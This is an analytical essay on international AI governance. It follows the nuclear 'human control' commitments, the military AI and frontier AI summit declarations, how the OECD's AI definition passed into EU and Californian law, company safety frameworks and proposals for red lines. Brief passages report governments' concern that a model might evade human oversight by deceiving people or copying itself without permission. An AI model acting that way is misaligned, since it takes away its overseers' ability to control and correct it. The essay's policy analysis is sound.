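In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning that leads to a launch order, as well as the order itself. If software interprets radar data as incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to decide then orders a launch, the software has largely determined the president's decision.

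The United States put the same sentence into its February 2023 draft declaration as a rule for all states, as the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reported. Many governments without nuclear weapons objected because they thought that agreeing on how to control the weapons would imply that having them was legitimate. The United States removed the sentence, and dozens of governments then endorsed the declaration. The deletion probably helped, although the negotiators changed other wording at the same time.

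The Seoul text repeated the sentence almost word for word, adding that it was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This addressed the earlier objection, and 63 governments accepted the text. But the sentence was now the main reason China refused to endorse it, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

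Two months later, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such joint statement by American and Chinese leaders. It was narrower than the Seoul sentence because it covered the decision but not the information behind it. China may have found this version easier to accept because it implied nothing about Chinese warning systems. China may also have preferred an agreement between equals to a text drafted by American allies.

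| Date | Who | Scope of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | All actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision |
| February 2023 | United States, as a draft for all states | The same |
| November 2023 | Endorsers of the US declaration | None |
| September 2024 | 63 governments in Seoul | The same as in 2022, with a clause on disarmament |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
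| February 2026 | Endorsers in A Coruña | None |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, by an American account | Military decisions that use AI, with no specific mention of nuclear weapons |

Attempts to turn the promise into a general rule have failed. In September 2025, an expert commission that the Dutch government set up after the first summit recommended a legally binding agreement, but the drafters in A Coruña ignored the recommendation. That autumn, Mexico sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, including the four that had already promised to keep people in control, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Those four seem willing to describe their own policy but not to let other governments set conditions on it.

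American politicians still treat the promise as a current commitment. In September 2026 Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, two Democratic members of Congress, urged President Trump to ask Xi to commit to keeping nuclear launches under human control. According to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026), they said that this principle already governed American policy. They were not reported to have mentioned the Lima statement, in which Xi had already agreed to something very similar.

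After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more decisions than the Lima statement but promises less about each one, because a person who only clicks "approve" still counts as involved. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

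Some analysts are still hopeful. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or on nuclear weapons. Such agreements would face little competition from traditional arms control, because the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed text.

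### Why no cascade followed

The obvious explanation for the fall in support is that the United States stopped backing the declarations. The Trump administration let work on the American declaration lapse in 2025, including three working groups that endorsing states had set up. In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy mentioned responsible AI only in a subtitle and called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". A month later the United States declined to endorse the A Coruña text.

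Trump's return to office can explain the fall in support better than it explains why no cascade of endorsements came earlier. The American declaration had more than 50 endorsers by March 2024 and gained only a few more that year, while American diplomats were still promoting it. The Hague text stopped at 57 endorsers and the Seoul text at 63. All three texts had full American support, and all stalled at about 60 governments before Trump returned.

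Some governments withheld support because they objected to the whole approach. Many states wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and suspected that the United States and its allies were offering "responsible" use as a substitute. Other governments had armies with little AI, so they had no pressing reason to take a position.

Tension between the United States and Europe also weakened support somewhat. Several delegates in A Coruña told Reuters that uncertainty about transatlantic relations had made governments hesitate, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The summit came just after weeks of alarm over a possible American annexation of Greenland. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments find it hard to sign statements of principle when they are unsure of their relationship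 with Washington.

Spain's list of signatories only partly supports transatlantic tension as an explanation for the fall in support. It includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, so most allies signed without the United States. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are missing, and all four were leaving the landmine treaty at about the same time. They may have wanted to avoid new limits while Russia threatens them, or to avoid annoying the United States, which they rely on for protection. But Finland, which also left the landmine treaty, did sign. The list is weakest outside Europe, where only 14 governments signed, and transatlantic tension does not explain that well.

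China's refusal had several possible causes. The nuclear sentence can't be the only one, because China still stayed out in 2026, when the sentence was gone. Its delegate in A Coruña, Li Chijiang, said that weapons must always remain under human control, a stronger demand than anything in the text he didn't endorse. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises a Beijing Daily article by Jin Liang, who argued that phrases such as "responsible use" were vague, that the rules could entrench Western countries' lead, and that China needed room to develop its own military AI. The last reason is the most candid, and it would apply to almost any text.

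Governments also disagreed about whether the new text was too vague or too specific. Jin thought it lacked practical force. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the summit, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies. Some states may have expected little from declarations and seen no point in signing a third, while others may have taken the text seriously and found details their armies disliked. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to observe them.

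The design of the summits also made a cascade harder. In threshold models, those who have joined stay joined, so each new member adds to the pressure on the rest. Treaty signatures accumulate in this way, but each REAIM summit issued a new document, and the count started again from zero. The drop from 63 to 45 means that governments that had accepted the general principles saw less reason to repeat them. It doesn't mean that 18 governments changed their minds about the Hague or Seoul texts, since none has formally withdrawn from them. Still, a government watching for momentum in 2026 would have seen support falling.

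### Whether a third of states matters

The Seoul text received 63 endorsements, two short of a third of the UN's members, which is Finnemore and Sikkink's minimum for a tipping point. Two more endorsements would probably not have changed much.

Which states join also matters, though more for some norms than for others. Sweijs and Romansky expect a cascade when a critical number of "key actors" accept a norm, much as Finnemore and Sikkink stress critical states. A small country that joined the landmine ban made its own farmers safer by clearing its fields, but a promise to test military AI carefully makes nobody safer if the country has no such systems. The norm protects people mainly if the armies with the most advanced systems follow it, and Russia has never been part of the process, while China left in 2024 and the United States in 2026.

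Broad support could still matter among countries that buy military AI rather than build it. If 60 or 70 governments refused to buy a system without test records, manufacturers would have a commercial reason to supply them. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to use REAIM for practical cooperation of this kind and to worry less about whether Washington and Beijing take part. That is sensible, but buyers would need American suppliers to cooperate because, as Just Security points out, much of the world's AI technology comes from the United States.

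Fewer than a third of states could also be enough if they were the right ones. If the United States and China agreed on a detailed rule and applied it to the systems they export, most other armies would meet it even without endorsing it.

### The move to the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea raised military AI at the UN General Assembly straight after the Seoul summit. Their resolution passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and Russia complained that the text reflected the views of a group that did not include all states. China neither opposed it nor abstained. Many governments that had not endorsed the summit texts were evidently willing to address the subject in a forum where they all had a seat.

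A vote commits a government to even less than an endorsement does. The sponsors based the resolution on the Seoul text but left out weapons of mass destruction. They mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect opinions on military AI other than autonomous weapons. He published these in the UN's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) and then recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process". The 159 votes in 2024 should not count as adoption. Counting them that way would put the norm past its tipping point that year, but the United States voted against the next resolution less than a year later, and endorsements fell in A Coruña.

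That second resolution set up three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, treat the UN discussions as a new forum for norms on military AI, and Just Security expected them to lead towards a working group open to every state. But small foreign ministries can't staff many negotiations at once, and Just Security predicted that governments would not agree to a formal process on military AI in general if they also moved the talks on autonomous weapons to the Assembly. The CCW's new mandate, which runs to 2028, makes that clash less immediate, but it also gives opponents of a broader process a reason to ask for delay.

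### The three tests

The wording, at least, could have turned out differently. Within three years, governments added the sentence on nuclear weapons, removed it, restored it and removed it again. Many governments that had rejected the sentence in 2023 accepted it once it came with a clause on disarmament, so the United States might have kept it in its own declaration by offering such a clause earlier. Participation could also have been different, since China endorsed the first text. A binding agreement was never likely, because the United States preferred voluntary norms even when it led the effort.

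Little reinforced the declarations once they were adopted. Each summit's drafters cited the previous texts, but the Seoul wording on control still lasted only 17 months. The American working groups might have created shared testing standards that armies would find hard to abandon, but they had less than a year to work before the administration changed. The declarations' content has survived better inside governments. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum requiring "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI used for national security. The A Coruña text, which his administration had refused to endorse, recommends the same four steps. These steps probably survived because armies want systems that work, and the memorandum justifies the tests as protection for American troops.

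The declarations did not keep the United States committed when its interests changed. It let its own initiative lapse, had no treaty to withdraw from and faced no visible consequences. That is good evidence against lock-in. The expectation that a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons has held up better, since it has outlasted a change of president in Washington. But it has not been tested much, because no leader is known to want a machine to make that decision. A harder test would come from a government that feared losing its missiles in a surprise attack and wanted to respond faster than people can. Depp describes Russia as a champion of nuclear systems that blur the line of human control, and Russia has endorsed none of these texts.

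## What the AI summits kept, dropped and passed into law

In February 2026, as support for the military AI declarations fell, a declaration on civilian AI drew more signatories than any earlier text in its series. By then, however, the series had dropped most of its original content. Governments met in 2023 to discuss catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models, but the 2026 text did not contain the word "risk". Some of the early wording lasted better in European and Californian law.

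### Four declarations

Britain hosted the first summit, on "frontier AI", at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The term meant general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the European Union (EU) and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models, whether deliberate or accidental. They were especially worried about cyberattacks and biotechnology, and about models that their makers could not fully control. Around the summit, Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test models and commissioned a scientific report under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as a minister told the UK Parliament.

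The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific texts, collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers named two "severe risks": that a model might help a non-state group build chemical or biological weapons, and that it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which the danger would be too high without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. China signed none of the Seoul texts.

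In Paris in February 2025, governments dropped the thresholds. The statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with an early list of signatories, praises the first two summits and "notes" the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk its signatories promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity". A year later in New Delhi, governments endorsed a text about spreading the benefits of AI. The final list of endorsers from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, up from the 88 countries and organisations that Fortune (2026) reported when the text came out.

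| Summit | Signatories | Words for the gravest risk | What governments promised | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | To identify shared risks and adopt policies on them | UK AI Safety Institute; international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries, EU. Ministers: 27 countries, EU | "severe risks" | To work on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Plan for a network of safety institutes |
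| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | None | To start a UN dialogue on AI and work on transparency | Public-interest AI platform; observatories on jobs and energy |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, EU, a UN agricultural fund | None; "potential security aspects" | To cooperate on voluntary projects | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools, uses and research |

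The phrase "deepening our understanding" appears in both the first summit text, from Bletchley, and the last, from New Delhi. At Bletchley, governments applied it to potential risks and ways to address them, and called the task "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they applied it to potential security aspects and wrote that it "remains important". A drafter probably worked from the older text, which makes the milder wording look deliberate. The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley text, counting "risks" and "risk-based", once in the Paris text and never in the New Delhi text, which uses "voluntary" ten times.

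The companies' promises changed in the same way. In Seoul, 16 companies accepted detailed safety commitments. In New Delhi, companies agreed to share aggregate data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages and cultural settings. Time noted that these "frontier AI commitments" did not overtly mention what the earlier summits had tried to coordinate.

### Why the focus moved to access

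The lists of signatories don't fit well with the simplest explanation for the weaker text, that a larger group can agree on less. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Governments that had already accepted a warning of catastrophe were willing to endorse a text that left it out. The newcomers can't have forced the change on them, especially as hosts write the first drafts and choose the agenda.

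As summit hosts, France wanted investment and a strong European AI industry, and India wanted to showcase its AI programme and speak for poorer countries. Britain had run a closed event about risk, whereas India admitted about 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), which describes the Indian summit as closer to a trade show than a policy conference.

India's choice also matched what most governments wanted. Before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with the skills and equipment to use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports these rankings. It also reports that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing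 power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which helps to explain the governments' ranking. A government with almost no computing power has little influence over whether a frontier model is safe, but it can ask for access.

Although the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text are 47 per cent of the UN's members, well above Finnemore and Sikkink's minimum of a third, they are poor evidence of a norm cascade, because the norm that spread was not the one the summits started with. Russia, Iran and Cuba endorsed the text without having to change anything they did. As with the REAIM summits, each host also started a new list of endorsers, so countries could drop the Bletchley declaration's warning without withdrawing from the declaration.

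### Why the United States refused Paris and endorsed New Delhi

The US vice president, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's statement, which by then had hardly any language on safety left for the United States to object to.

Brookings notes that the New Delhi text refers repeatedly to voluntary and non-binding frameworks, and suggests that Washington may accept this kind of cooperation while opposing global rules. This is only part of the explanation, because the Paris statement was not binding either. The two texts differed more in content. In Paris, signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance, wanted AI to be "sustainable for people and the planet", and listed gender equality among the questions to consider. In New Delhi, they mentioned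 neither the UN nor gender equality, discussed energy in terms of efficiency, promised to respect national sovereignty, and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation in New Delhi and attacked ideas that the Indian drafters had left out of the declaration. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he criticised "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", claimed the UN dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear", and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States still endorsed the declaration, which suggests that it saw nothing in the text resembling global governance.

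The United States also had a commercial reason to sign. In the speech, Kratsios announced loans, technical volunteers and other support for countries that buy American chips and models. Refusing to sign India's declaration would have been at odds with seeking Indian customers, though no official has given this as the reason for signing.

The Wire, citing British media, reported that the prime minister's office could not agree to every part of the Paris text. Officials complained that it offered too little practical clarity on governance and did not deal properly with national security. Yet Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which covers the security of AI systems but mentions neither governance nor national security. Britain's wish to stay close to Washington therefore seems a better explanation for both decisions than the reasons officials gave.

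### How one definition reached several laws

In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted non-binding principles on AI. They defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the OECD revised the definition to allow for "explicit or implicit objectives", since a model may pick up aims that nobody wrote down, and added "content" to the list of outputs to cover chatbots and image generators. Under the new definition, a system also "infers" from its input how to produce an output.

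European legislators were then finishing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had included an annex listing the techniques that counted as AI, but legislators dropped it. The final definition shares thirty consecutive words with the OECD's 2023 revision and keeps the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" from the OECD's 2019 version.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its definition of an AI system is almost identical to the OECD's, but changes "can influence" to "may influence". California legislators used a shortened version of the OECD's definition in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier AI.

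When a law borrows a definition, the wording can determine who must comply. A bank that scores loan applicants with a model trained on past loans has an AI system under the EU definition, because the model infers how to score them. A bank that applies a fixed formula written by its staff probably does not. Anyone who wanted the definition to cover both banks would have needed to win that argument at the OECD or in Brussels in 2023, before the verb "infer" entered a treaty and laws on two continents.

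Borrowing went both ways. In June 2023, five months before the OECD's revision, the European Parliament adopted "explicit or implicit objectives" in its position on the AI Act. At that time 22 of the EU's 27 members belonged to the OECD, and officials from the same governments followed both negotiations. The two texts therefore match partly because people worked on both at once, and it is impossible to say exactly which came first.

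Common authorship explains how the words got into the law, but it doesn't explain as well why later drafters kept them. In the preamble to the AI Act, EU legislators wrote that they wanted the definition closely aligned with the work of international organisations to give legal certainty and win wide acceptance. The Council of Europe's explanatory report also cites the OECD's definition and the need for international cooperation. This is Arthur's coordination effect. A company that sells the same product in Paris, London and San Francisco benefits from a single definition, and each new law that uses that definition makes a different one more awkward.

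The UN's space resolutions were written into a treaty in a similar way, although they restricted what states could do. A definition of AI restricts nobody by itself, which is probably one reason it spread so easily. It also has no effect on weapons, because the AI Act exempts military uses and the Council of Europe's convention exempts national defence.

### From the Seoul commitments to Europe and California

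The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA) each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework should set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be "intolerable" and explain how the company will keep its models below them. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as firms from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China.

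Two later sets of rules include similar provisions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them either way. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, applies directly to large developers of frontier models.

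| Subject | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | California's SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | "Severe risks", not defined | "Systemic risks", including four named ones: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Who sets thresholds | The company, with input from trusted actors such as its home government | The company, using measurable tiers | The company |
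| Publishing the framework | Yes | To the EU's AI Office, with a public summary if needed to assess or reduce risk | Yes |
| Testing by outsiders | To consider "as appropriate" | Required, with exceptions | The company describes how it uses outsiders |
| If safeguards are inadequate | Do not develop or deploy | Proceed only if risks are acceptable | No rule; the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy |
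| Penalty | None | Under the AI Act, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

Both sets of rules add enforcement. SB 53 also defines catastrophe in numbers and requires companies to report serious safety incidents to the state, neither of which the companies had promised in Seoul.

The most important omission is in California, where SB 53 leaves out the promise to stop. The law requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, but a framework with weak limits would satisfy it. An earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and appointed a group of experts, whose report stressed transparency. Wiener then wrote SB 53 along those lines. In Europe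 the promise to stop remains, though the company itself judges first whether the risk is acceptable.

The ministers at Seoul had also said that governments would help identify the thresholds, with proposals in time for Paris. The UK government presented this as the first agreement among countries to develop shared thresholds, but governments never produced them. Only the companies' part of the Seoul agreement passed into law. Under both sets of rules, each company sets its own thresholds, and governments check whether it has done so and kept to them. Two companies could therefore set very different limits for the same danger and both comply.

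### Common authors or path dependence

The resemblance between Seoul, Brussels and Sacramento proves little by itself, because all three could have copied older company policies. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies before the Seoul summit. It found that all three policies set capability thresholds, prescribed stronger security as a model approached them, and included conditions for halting work. The Seoul commitments largely generalised what these three companies had already chosen to do.

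The timing also counts against Seoul as the origin. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the summit, and it already required developers to write safety protocols. EU legislators agreed in December 2023 that makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. A few people also worked on several of these texts. Bengio led the scientific report that came out of Bletchley and chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU code. He, Wiener and Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, have all signed a call for international limits on AI. People who share views often write similar rules even when no earlier text requires them to.

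Still, the Seoul commitments had an effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no safety frameworks in May 2024, and each published one within about a week of the Paris summit, the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. Several other signatories missed it. The deadline turned a practice of three other companies into something closer to an industry standard. Californian legislators then treated it as one, noting in the findings of SB 53 that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily.

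Companies preferred rules that matched what they already did. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would formalise practices that leading companies already followed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU code as complying with Californian rules. This request is an unusually clear example of a coordination effect, in which a company that already meets one set of rules asks the next government to accept the same work. The AI Act required the code's drafters to take account of international approaches, so they had a legal reason to use existing texts as well as a practical one.

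Shared authors and company practice therefore explain most of the content, and path dependence explains why legislators on two continents chose company frameworks when licensing was a serious alternative. In 2023 some American senators proposed licences for developers of powerful AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested the same to Congress. Once a dozen companies had frameworks and staff to maintain them, a licensing system would have had to compete with an arrangement already in place.

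This is close to what Rabitz expects, but he doesn't distinguish between clauses. Here the procedures became binding while the most demanding promise weakened. That promise had started to weaken before California legislated. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

### Proposals for red lines

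A red line for AI is a use or behaviour that governments would prohibit in all circumstances. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list of red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, including models that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)*, they put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross these lines.

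A larger campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to reach an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Bengio, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisers want the agreement to build on companies' voluntary commitments, such as those made in Seoul, much as the Outer Space Treaty built on UN declarations.

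The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they are the least that rivals can agree on. They cite lines that governments have already accepted, but these examples are weaker than they look. The organisers say the United States and China agreed not to delegate nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to AI. The two countries' Lima statement of 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The organisers also cite a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance that UNESCO's members adopted, but it was part of a non-binding recommendation, and governments that voted for it still practise mass surveillance.

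The campaign endorses no particular list, which lets people with different worries sign, but some lines have much better prospects than others. Few governments or companies want a model that copies itself across the internet without permission, so they would give up little by banning it, as with blinding lasers. A ban on releasing powerful hacking agents would affect a capability that intelligence services value. A ban on killing without meaningful human control would reopen the Geneva dispute. Every line also needs a test for when it has been crossed. Engineers can at least try to design one for self-copying models, but it is much harder for "manipulation" because people disagree about what counts.

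The EU has gone furthest towards binding prohibitions. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned several practices, including social scoring and indiscriminately scraping images from the internet to build databases of faces. These bans cover uses of AI, whereas most of the scientists' list concerns what a model might do by itself.

No worldwide agreement is in sight for the end of 2026, which fits the view that agreement will come only after a crisis. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments that host AI companies to agree on red lines and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). He also planned to write to the companies. He said that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over the technology (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 24 November, five weeks before the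 campaign's deadline, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a framework on AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

### The UN dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Kratsios criticised, came from a 2024 agreement among UN members. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member could take part, along with companies and campaigners. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the UN's forum on cyber operations, led it with Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Delegates discussed safety, human oversight and access to AI, but did not negotiate rules.

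A 40-member scientific panel, chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, supports the dialogue. In its first report, the panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. The chairs chose not to recommend policies for fear of politicising the evidence. That may protect the panel's standing, but it leaves governments to draw the policy conclusions, which they disagree about far more than the science.

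Tanner and colleagues report that several specialists who discussed the session afterwards saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has three years. The United States had called the dialogue a source of fear, but it still sent a White House adviser to Geneva, where she emphasised growth and the adoption of AI.

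Other groups are competing to shape international AI norms. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring growth in AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project that will probably be based in Shanghai. The UN has the widest membership, but neither China nor the United States conducts its AI diplomacy mainly there.

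Guterres told the Security Council in November that governments should use the dialogue and the panel to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of checking risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The Seoul ministers had planned something similar in 2024. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) stresses how much now depends on who succeeds him.

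### The three tests

If Donald Trump had lost the 2024 election, an American government that had helped to write the Seoul texts would have gone to Paris, and the thresholds might have survived. But France would still have wanted to talk about investment, and most governments would still have cared more about access than about frontier risk. The definition of AI could also have been different, since the European Commission had proposed a list of techniques. The choice between licences and company frameworks remained open until 2024, but frameworks had the advantage because companies could write them without waiting for a law.

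Almost nothing tied drafters to earlier summit declarations, which they cited politely while discarding the content. Norms were reinforced more strongly where organisations had already acted on them. Companies had hired staff and built tests to meet their frameworks, and officials had written the OECD's definition into laws that businesses now follow. The safety institutes also outlasted the language that created them, because a government that wants secure AI has a use for people who can test it, whatever it thinks of the word "safety". The Trump administration removed that word from the American institute's name, but Brookings reports that the institute still convenes the international network. In May 2026 the institute announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

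The United States was the main test of whether summit commitments survive a change in a government's interests. It abandoned the Bletchley language within fifteen months of signing it, with no visible consequences. But in June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. His reasons were mostly about security, and he ruled out any licensing requirement, so the order is better evidence of a lasting government interest in testing than of lock-in. Binding rules have had a milder test. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, which shows that laws can also give way under pressure. But the EU had to amend its legislation in public to do this, which is more than any government had to do to abandon the Bletchley warning.
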